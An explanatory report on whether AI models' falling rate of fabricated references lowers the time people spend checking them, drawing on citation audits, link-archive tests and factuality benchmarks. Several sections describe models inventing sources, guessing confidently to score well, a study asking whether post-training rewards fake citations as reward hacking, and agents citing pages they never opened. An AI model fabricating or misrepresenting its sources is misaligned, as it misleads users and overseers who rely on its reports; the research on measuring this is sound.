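# Will people have less checking to do as AI models make fewer errors?

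## What the burden of checking consists of

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often cite journal articles, court cases and web pages in the text they write, and some of these sources do not exist. Anyone who wants to rely on the text therefore has to check it, and the time people spend doing so is the verification burden. Models fabricate fewer references than they did in 2023, but this does not necessarily reduce the burden, because a checker who cannot tell in advance which references are wrong has to look up all of them.

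Fabricated references make a good test case, mainly because a cited work either exists or does not. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that publishers' databases hold a correct value for every field of a bibliographic entry, whereas the truth of free text is often ambiguous. Researchers can therefore count these errors on a very large scale, as in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin and colleagues, 2026), which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

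In 2023 the researchers Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited; 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some models still do. By late November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links from a site that tracks withdrawn papers, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". References are among the easiest AI outputs to check. If the burden of checking them does not shrink, it will probably be no lighter for outputs without a database of right answers.

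### Four ways a citation can fail

The cited work may not exist, which is fabrication in the strict sense. In a well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up.

A citation can refer to a real work but get its details wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, lists the usual errors as the wrong journal or conference, the wrong year, or an identifier such as a DOI that is invalid or belongs to another paper. These errors are common even when a model can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three search-enabled models for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers and scored up to nine fields in each. The models got 83.6% of fields right but only 50.9% of entries entirely right. If the errors were independent across eight or nine fields, only 20 to 24% of entries would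 have been entirely right, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found some entries in which author, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another paper, and others with a single error.

Studies differ on when a citation with wrong details counts as fabricated. *CiteAudit* labels any citation with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) classifies a real court case as fabricated if it carries the wrong reporter citation, the volume and page that tell a lawyer where to find the decision. Under the definition used here, a reference is fabricated only if the work does not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) contrasts fabrication with a typo such as "Smtih" for "Smith", which still lets a reader find the paper. Whether a reader can find the work is a practical test, but it leaves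 some cases hard to classify. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a citation in a 2021 conference paper that returned nothing in Google Scholar or in DBLP, a computer science index. Only extensive manual searching turned up the real article, by the same authors at the same venue, under a much longer title. Some of the spread between published fabrication rates comes from these differences in classification and not from the models.

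A web citation can also fail because the link is dead, and clicking on it doesn't show a reader whether the page ever existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They call the link stale if the archive holds a copy, and hallucinated if it holds none, because the page then probably never existed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, a system that searches in many steps and writes a long report, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% had no archived copy. This test can misclassify links, since a real page that was never archived looks the same as one that never existed.

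Finally, the work may be real, correctly described and easy to open, yet not support the claim. Medical researchers have studied this failure for decades and call it quotation error. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, where a "quotation" means any claim that an author attributes to a source. They found 16.9% of quotations wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one example of a minor error, a paper reported "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In an example of a serious error, a paper made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

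Those quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so people wrote nearly all of them without chatbots, and the error rate, which serves as a human baseline, did not improve over the period. A model that never invented a work, and otherwise cited as carefully as the average medical author, would still misrepresent its source about one time in six. In *Agent Skill*, the biostatistician and blogger Turner (2026) makes a similar point about his own writing. He adds every reference by hand, so he cannot cite a work that does not exist, but he still finds it easy to claim more than a source supports, and he once cited a 2009 article when he meant one from 2007.

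### Existence checks and support checks

Two kinds of checks catch these failures. An existence check means looking up whether the cited work exists and whether its details are right. A support check means reading the work to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

Checking that a cited work exists takes almost no effort for a well-known article. It takes longer for a whole reference list because, as *citecheck* (2026) notes, authors have to compare each entry with several registries. It also takes longer when the first search finds nothing, because showing that a work does not exist means searching everywhere it might be. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), which screened published papers for untraceable references, had to check by hand every citation without a perfect match online. Many of these were legitimate citations of earlier versions of preprints, or of conference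 papers that the databases store inconsistently.

A quick search can also make a bad citation look sound. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* warns, of its own automated judge, that one search will often confirm the name of a legal case without confirming the reporter citation attached to it. Tay describes a worse problem in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar creates stub records, marked "[CITATION]", for works it has seen only in other papers' bibliographies, so once a few papers have cited an invented article, a search for it can return a record.

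Support checks take far longer, mostly because of the reading. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) had annotators compare machine-written summaries with their source documents, and they spent most of their time locating the relevant passage. The best available timing comes from a related task, checking claims from chatbot answers against web pages. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), three professional annotators judged each of 1,913 claims. One judgement took about three minutes, and the work cost about $7.50 per claim. A scholarly support check may take longer, since the annotators had candidate pages in front of them and did not have to track down a long article behind a paywall. It may take less time where the citation gives a page number. Baethge and Jergas, who have done a good deal of this work, call double-checking "often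 straightforward" but say it always involves personal judgement. People are more likely to disagree about whether a source supports a claim than about whether the source exists.

There are also more support checks than existence checks, because authors cite some sources for more than one claim. In its trial runs, the checking tool *RefVerifier* (2026) processed manuscripts with a median of 39 references and 60.5 claims, or about 1.55 claims per reference. Baethge and Jergas report almost the same ratio, 1.56, for medicine. Assume that an existence check takes one minute and a support check takes three. A paper with those median counts then needs 39 minutes of existence checks and about three hours of support checks. A model that never fabricated a reference would save at most the 39 minutes, or 18% of the total, and only if the checker trusted it enough to skip the existence checks. It would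 also add a little reading, because the checker would have to read real articles in place of invented ones.

### The arithmetic of checking

The verification burden is a simple product:

**B = N × s × t**

N is the number of items, s is the share that someone checks, and t is the minutes per check. The items are references for existence checks and claims with citations for support checks. The error rate is not in the formula, so a lower one can reduce the burden only if it leads people to check a smaller share of items or spend less time on each.

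Checking is supposed to leave fewer errors behind, and a second formula gives the number that remain:

**U = N × e × (1 − s(1 − m))**

The error rate e is the share of items that are wrong before review, so N items contain N × e errors. A reviewer examines a share s of the items. The miss rate m is the share of examined errors that the reviewer passes as correct, so the reviewer catches s(1 − m) of all errors and the rest go through. The formula holds if people choose what to check without knowing where the errors are. A useful warning signal would raise the share of errors examined above s, and fewer errors would go through than the formula gives.

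Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, described a real case in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent sources, had checked all the references. After several rounds of revision, a journal editor queried a reference that turned out to be fabricated. Topaz may have examined the reference and passed it, which would count towards m. Or the chatbot may have added it during a later revision, in which case nobody had examined it and the problem lay in s. The two errors need different remedies, although they would have looked the same in the published paper.

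Now take 100 references, with one minute per check, every reference checked and no misses.

| Error rate | Burden | Fabrications found | Minutes per fabrication found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 minutes | 20 | 5 |
| 5% | 100 minutes | 5 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 minutes | 1 | 100 |

The burden of checking is 100 minutes in every row, but the checker finds fewer fabrications as the error rate falls, from one every five minutes at an error rate of 20% to one in the full 100 minutes at 1%.

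The example leaves out the extra searching when a reference fails to turn up. If each such case takes ten more minutes, the total is 300 minutes at a 20% error rate and 110 minutes at 1%. Better models therefore reduce the time spent on this extra searching, but the initial search still takes 100 minutes.

In general, the time per fabrication found is t / (e(1 − m)). It doesn't depend on the share of the list checked, because someone who checks a random half spends half the time and finds, on average, half the fabrications. At a 1% error rate, with no misses, existence checks are worthwhile, roughly, if catching one fabrication is worth more than 100 minutes of work. It easily is for a lawyer who risks a sanction, but it may not be for a student taking private notes.

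The second formula also provides the best argument for checking less. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate, and a reviewer checks all 100 references but misses one fabrication in ten. Two fabrications remain. If the error rate is 1%, only one remains even when nobody checks, so the user has half as many undetected errors and spends no time checking. Whether one fabrication per 100 references is acceptable depends on the use, and it plainly is not acceptable in a court filing.

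### Three forecasting questions

"Will there be less checking?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The burden of checking one output, such as a report, brief or paper, falls if people check a smaller share of it or check faster, and rises if it contains more to check. The number of items to check varies widely. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch counted between 3 and 24 links per query from models with ordinary web search and 113 from Google's deep research agent. At a minute per link, checking that every link in one answer from that agent exists would take nearly two hours.

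The total burden of checking is the burden per output multiplied by the number of outputs that someone has to check. If each report takes half as long to check but people commission three times as many, they spend 50% more time checking than before.

A lower error rate directly reduces the number of undetected errors, but growth in use can cancel the gain. Tay cites a study of the biomedical literature by Topaz and colleagues. In 2023, roughly one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference; by early 2026 it was one in 277, even though newer models had become less prone to fabrication. Likely reasons include wider use of AI in writing and the months between writing a paper and publishing it.

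Extending the example slightly shows how the answers can diverge. At first, people check all 100 references in one output, which takes 100 minutes. With a 20% error rate and a 10% miss rate, two fabrications go undetected. If the error rate then drops to 1%, and people check only half of the references but produce three such outputs, the burden per output falls to 50 minutes while the total burden rises to 150 minutes. Total undetected errors fall slightly, from 2 to 1.65.

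That last figure assumes that reviewers still miss only one error in ten. They may do worse once errors are rare, because they overlook them, put less effort into looking, or face fabrications that are harder to recognise. If they miss half of the errors, the expected number left undetected across the three outputs is 2.25, which is more than with the older, much less accurate model.

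## Fabricated references when a model answers from memory

The number of fabricated references a checker has to find depends first on whether the model can look anything up. Without retrieval, which gives a model search results or documents to draw on, the model has only what it retained from training. Most of the early studies tested models without retrieval, and many people still use chatbots this way.

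### Why models invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. References follow a few standard formats, so a model can produce a well-formed one without having retained any particular work. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing method that ranks customers by their purchases. It returned a reference to a nonexistent 2010 journal article by four authors. Some of the authors' names, the first words of the title and the journal's name came from different real works, and the model appears to have filled in the rest.

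How well a model remembers a work depends on how often the work appeared in its training text, and citation counts are a rough measure of that. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 entries, 15 were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched nothing. Among the entries for real papers, accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and from about 1,250 GPT-4.1 reproduced many entries almost word for word. Titles and first authors were the first details to become accurate as citations increased. GPT-4.1 almost never got the co-authors or journal name right for papers with fewer than around 1,000 citations, and it still got both wrong for one paper with more than 12,000. Whether it got the year right was essentially unrelated to citation count.

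This was a small test of one model in one field. An invented paper has no citations, so the thresholds show only how faithfully GPT-4.1 reproduces real papers. It is reasonable to infer that a model invents references when it has seen too little of a work to reproduce it, though Niimi did not measure this directly.

Models can also get references to famous works wrong. One of Niimi's entries combined author names from two well-known papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images, with a title that belongs to neither and sounds like a survey article. Niimi attributes this to interference between similar and frequently repeated entries.

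Models are more likely to fabricate references to new papers, because these have had little time to spread through the training text, and papers published after the training data ends are missing from it. *GhostCite* found that 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. A model without search is therefore least able to give valid references when people ask for the latest research.

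Poor recall explains why a model cannot give the right reference, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying it has none. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models do this because standard training and evaluation reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* starts from this argument. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is positive only if p is above one half, so the model with a 10% chance now loses an average of 0.8 points per guess.

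The same incentive applies to references if nobody looks them up. An evaluator who only counts the sources in an answer gives an invented source as much credit as a real one.

### Comparisons under one method

The best evidence on whether newer models fabricate less comes from studies that gave the same task to an older and a newer model. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short papers on 42 general topics, such as the effects of Brexit on the British economy, with at least five scholarly sources in each. They counted a work as real if they could find one with the same or nearly the same title and authors, and treated a wrong journal or year as an error rather than a fabrication. Before calling an article fabricated, they browsed the journal issue in which it should have appeared. GPT-3.5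 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. But both models fabricated 70% of the book chapters they cited, although there were only 33 of them.

GPT-4 also cited more works than GPT-3.5, 414 compared with 222. The share of references that were fabricated fell by two thirds, but the number of fabrications fell by much less, from 121 to 74. Because GPT-4 cited more, its papers would have taken longer to check, 414 minutes rather than 222 at a minute per existence check.

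In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with ten models and 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search and were told to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how well its title, authors and year matched an entry in one of three scholarly databases. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated in the main results, and used a cutoff of 65 in a sensitivity test.

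| Model | References given | Fabricated, bar at 80 | Fabricated, bar at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With either cutoff, OpenAI's small model improved between generations, while Anthropic's got worse. The lower cutoff gives the better estimate of the rates. Naser had another model use web search to look up a sample of 225 references. Of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, which the main results count as hallucinated, 71 were real, as were 8 of the 75 that had scored below 65. Applying these shares to the whole collection gives an overall fabrication rate of about 17%, compared with 41.7% in the main results. The drop from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini also shrinks, from three quarters to a little under half.

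GPT-5-mini achieved its lower rate partly by citing less. It gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini and, with the threshold at 65, about half as many real ones (3,224 against 6,519). Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained its GPT-5 models to cite only when their confidence is high. If so, they are doing what a penalty for wrong answers would encourage, which reduces the number of references to check as well as the error rate. But users who need a full reference list have to find the remaining works some other way.

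Naser could not determine why Haiku got worse, but offers several possible explanations, including a change in the training data and a lack of testing for citation accuracy at Anthropic. The study left out each developer's largest models. In the two families where Naser could compare sizes, the larger model fabricated less, so the best models of the same generation probably fabricate references less often than the models tested.

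Naser's fabrication rates for recent and foundational papers are also inconsistent with the overall rate. Naser reports that the models fabricated 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent papers, 55.0% when it asked for foundational ones, and 41.7% overall, but an average cannot be lower than both of its parts. Some prompts let models pick from a list of real papers, which could have lowered the overall rate, but the published test statistics imply that the comparison covered nearly all of the references. The direction of the difference is more credible than its size, because it was the same for all ten models and agrees with the pattern by year in *GhostCite*.

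The fabrication rate can depend as much on the topic as on the model. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. They found that 35 of its 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

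The highest fabrication rate in any one review was 46%, for digital treatments of binge eating disorder. Linardon and colleagues note that only about a dozen clinical trials exist on that subject, compared with more than 100 for depression, yet the prompt asked for at least 20 citations. For body dysmorphic disorder, however, the general review had a higher rate than the narrower one. Each review had only 17 to 36 references, so differences between general and narrower reviews could be due to chance. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is statistically clearer.

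The average fabrication rate is therefore a poor guide to how much to check. Someone who has seen a model fabricate few references on well-known subjects may expect the same on an obscure one, where the rate can be several times higher.

### Why the figures do not form a trend line

The published rates of fabricated references can't be compared directly across years, because the studies set different tasks. Walters and Wilder found a rate of 18% for GPT-4 in 2023, and Linardon and colleagues found 19.9% for GPT-4o two years later. GPT-4 had to find at least five sources on a broad subject, whereas GPT-4o had to find at least 20, preferably from the previous ten years, and some of them on conditions that few people study. On depression, the subject most like Walters and Wilder's topics, GPT-4o's rate was a third of GPT-4's.

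| Study | Models | What the prompt asked for | What counts as real | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Papers on general topics, at least 5 sources | Title and authors match or nearly match | 55% and 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviews on three mental disorders, at least 20 sources | Title and authors closely match | 19.9% |
| Naser | Ten small and mid-sized models | At least 8 papers on a specialised topic | Combined match score of 80 or more | 11.4% to 56.8% |
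| *GhostCite* | 13 models of varied size | 10, 20 or 30 references in one area of computer science | Title more than 90% similar | 14.2% to 94.9% |

*GhostCite* reports the widest range of fabrication rates, from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for one of Tencent's. The rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.9% for GPT-5. The researchers turned online search on for some runs and off for others, found no consistent effect, and pooled the results, so not all of these answers came from memory. Across the 40 areas of computer science they asked about, the average rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

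GPT-5's result looks odd beside Naser's 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the same generation. The prompts probably explain much of the gap. *GhostCite* asked for 30 references at a time in a fixed format, so a model couldn't leave out doubtful ones without falling short, and GPT-5 supplied 28,366 of the 28,800 requested. Naser set a minimum but also told models to leave out papers they were unsure of, and GPT-5-mini gave far fewer references than most of the others.

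The same model can have very different fabrication rates in different studies. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 33.5% of its references in Naser's main results and 45.8% in *GhostCite*, while the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 was 28.9% in Naser's and 14.2% in *GhostCite*. A stricter matching rule in one study can't alone explain these differences, because it would have moved both models' rates in the same direction.

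Repeating an old test on new models is a sounder way to measure progress. Queen and Zou reused Walters and Wilder's prompts and found that recent models rarely fabricate citations, which is better evidence of improvement than any trend inferred from the table. The finding applies to broad topics of the kind a first-year student might write about, where a model's memory is most reliable.

### Post-training and the request for sources

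If scoring encourages guessing, models should guess more after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests this by comparing successive versions of the same open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Comparing ChatGPT with Claude would not isolate the effect of post-training, because the two differ in many other ways. The twelve versions, or checkpoints, came from three model families with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and checkpoints from three later stages of post-training.

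Every checkpoint answered 900 questions in law, medicine and other academic fields. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. On the rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the fully post-trained ones.

These percentages are shares of answers, so they are not comparable with the rates in the table above, which are shares of references. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is, which can make the rate per answer much higher than the rate per reference. If each reference has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a list of eight contains at least one invention 57% of the time. In this study the fully post-trained models gave only about 1.3 to 1.4 citations per answer, so their rate per reference was probably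 high too.

An answer with no citations counts as free of fabrication, even if it rambles or ignores the question, and this lowers the base models' fabrication rates. Across all questions and prompts, the base models cited something in 5 to 21% of their answers, compared with 76 to 84% for the fully post-trained versions. Part of the rise from 4.8% to 56.7% therefore comes from models learning to cite at all.

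The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the effect. In the three original base models, the request for citations reduced fabrication, mostly because they stopped citing altogether. In a fourth base model, added later, fabrication rose from 48% to 72%, similar to the post-trained models.

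Telling the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation had the opposite effect, reducing the share of all answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. How a user words the request can evidently change how many references there are to check and how many of them are false.

Naser makes the stronger claim that models fabricate references only when asked for them. The evidence is that the models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite any papers, so the result shows that the models followed the instruction and is little evidence of what they do when nobody mentions sources.

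*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautiously concludes that models are "possibly" rewarded for faking sources. Before querying any model, the study publicly registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most sharply for real but rarely cited works, where an honest answer is available but hard to recall. Fabrication instead rose for every kind of question, and the study found no sharper rise for rarely cited works. With twelve checkpoints, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. A second analysis with fifteen checkpoints had an 83% chance and also found no sharper rise for these works.

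The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the idea that training rewards fabricated references. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers. The later stages, which do use rewards or preferences, added less. The same pattern could appear if a model simply learns to do what people ask, and so supplies sources on request whether or not it has any. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two explanations.

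The study does show how a careless reward could make things worse. A simple evaluator that scored only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the works existed, rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This preference nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the evaluator was rewarding quantity.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than the comparisons. An automated judge flagged citations as fabricated, and 12 of the 60 flags that the researcher checked by hand were wrong. The models tested are also small by current standards, and none is a closed commercial model.

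In the study, researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model while it was writing citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from questions it had not seen, the probe ranked the fabricated one as more suspect 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. So the activations of at least this small model carry information about which of its references are fabricated, though readers can't see that information in the finished text. Developers could in principle use it to warn readers about suspect references, which might let people safely check less. The study did not test whether this works in larger models.

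### What the current factuality scores count

For the newest models, the available scores without search mostly measure general factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the most informative test, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, each with a short, exact answer. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them that leaving a question unanswered is better than getting it wrong.

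The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This applies the one-point penalty from the example above, and a model that declines every question scores zero. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

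This last figure is a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all the answers it gave. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest in the original test. It therefore answered 26% of the remaining 84% of questions wrongly, or about 22% of all questions, which is more than it answered correctly. A checker sees only the answers a model gives and wants to know what share of those are wrong. One can calculate that share from the published scores by leaving partially correct answers aside.

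| Model | Question set | Right, % of questions | Wrong, % of questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57 | 37 | 86% | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7 |

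The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More than half of the answers given by Haiku 4.5 were wrong, and the same was true of GPT-5. Haiku's hallucination rate is far lower because it declined more questions.

Recall has improved a great deal in a year. In the original test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, 4.8. Later, but before the release of Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 33. After its release, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

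In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark. This lowered most models' scores, so results on the new version, v1.1, can't be compared with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer far more often, and only about one in fourteen of its answers is wrong. Someone checking Gemini's output therefore has fewer errors to find but more unanswered questions to look up.

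A low hallucination rate on its own proves little. The lowest rate in the October version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest in the earlier ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has only about a billion parameters, so it must have known few of the answers and declined nearly everything it could not answer.

The developers' own reports are of limited help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical document that accompanies a release, includes results from an internal hallucination benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is more specific, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. On questions drawn from Wikipedia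 articles that existed in only one language, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. Models can evidently learn to say they don't know, at least when a test offers that option.

None of these scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 measures how often the model fabricates references. AA-Omniscience deliberately avoids questions about publication details, except in fields such as law where the text itself is the subject. Better recall and more frequent abstention should both reduce fabrication. The newest models therefore very probably invent fewer references from memory than the models that Naser and *GhostCite* tested, but the scores don't show how many fewer.

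Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates in the original AA-Omniscience test but the highest fabrication rate of Naser's ten models. The benchmark didn't penalize models for leaving questions blank, whereas Naser asked for at least eight papers. People who want a reference list usually write prompts closer to Naser's.

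## Fabricated references when a model can search

Most chatbots can now search the web, so a model can copy a reference from a page it has found instead of recalling it. This makes fabrication much rarer. Rao and colleagues cite a medical study by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which only 40 to 70% of the links that models gave without web access were valid. When Rao and colleagues tested ten systems with search, between 82 and 95% of links worked. Search does not eliminate invented sources, but many of the errors a checker will still find involve real sources that do not support the claim.

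### Where a false reference can still enter

Retrieval takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can cause an error in the reference list. The model first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of the prompts and GPT-5.3 on 140. A model that doesn't search writes any references from memory, though the user may assume it looked them up.

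If the model does search, it condenses the prompt into one or more short queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages for each. The engine finds these pages in its index, a stored record of the web that is always somewhat out of date, so some of them may have moved or disappeared. The model can therefore copy a page's address correctly and still give the reader a dead link to a page that once existed.

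The model then selects the pages it will use, often without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the short extracts in search results, which can leave out the conditions attached to a finding.

The model combines what it has retrieved with what it learned in training. It may even write a sentence from training alone and then pick a retrieved page to cite for it. Rao and colleagues mention an experiment by Wallat and colleagues (2024) in which up to 57% of citations came about this way. The cited page exists and looks relevant, but it may not support the claim.

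The last step is writing the citation. A system can copy the address straight from its record of the pages it visited, so the model cannot alter it. If the model types the address as text instead, it can produce one that follows a website's usual pattern but leads nowhere. Rao and colleagues suspect that deep research agents do this by blending patterns from several retrieved pages, though they could not look inside the systems to confirm it. In real conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, about 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT and Claude cited did not appear in the search results, compared with under 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek.

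Bibliographic details leave more room for error than web addresses do. A web page may not show a paper's volume or page numbers, so the model may fill them in from memory.

### Ten systems and their links

Rao and colleagues tried to open every link in the answers that ten systems had given to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, then ran their Wayback Machine test on the links that failed. They report a dataset of 53,090 links, but that appears to be the total for all 23 systems in the benchmark they used. The ten systems for which they report rates gave 23,269 links.

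| System | Type | Links | Failed | Failed with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ordinary search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | Deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
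| GPT-4.1 mini | Ordinary search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | Ordinary search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | Ordinary search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Between 3 and 13% of links therefore showed no sign of ever having led to a page. Rao and colleagues pooled the systems by type and found a rate of 10.7% for deep research agents, against 4.8% for ordinary search. The deep research figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of that group's links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight systems with ordinary search. Google's agent had a higher rate than Google's models with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than OpenAI's models with ordinary search. Because the two agents differ so much, the comparison can't show that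 deep research itself leads to more fabrication.

The gap is wider for the person checking because the number of links also differs. An average report from Google's agent had 113 links, about 15 of them with no archived copy. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links, and one or two had no archived copy. GPT-4.1 gave only about three, so someone would have to check five or six of its answers to find one link without an archived copy.

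About 109 links from the four OpenAI models with ordinary search failed, and the archive held no copy of any of those pages. A real search index contains at least some pages that have since disappeared, so Rao and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that the models made up the addresses.

Their second dataset is much larger, but it shows the state of the pages that search tools found rather than of the links in finished answers. They gave three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) questions written by experts in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 addresses from the search tools' records. Even among these addresses, 8.2% failed. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude it was 17.4% in medicine but only 4.0% in mathematics.

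In the first dataset, the systems with ordinary search had a pooled failure rate of 6.8%. Stale search results alone could produce about that many dead links, so the evidence that models invented some of the addresses depends on the archive test.

### What a missing archive copy shows

Gaps in the archive can make the test overstate fabrication. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their rates conservative lower bounds.

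Amani and colleagues applied the same test to newer systems and classified 1 to 2% of cited links as hallucinated. The models had chosen some of these links from the search results, so a search engine had presumably found something at those addresses. For at least some of them, a gap in the archive is a more likely explanation than invention.

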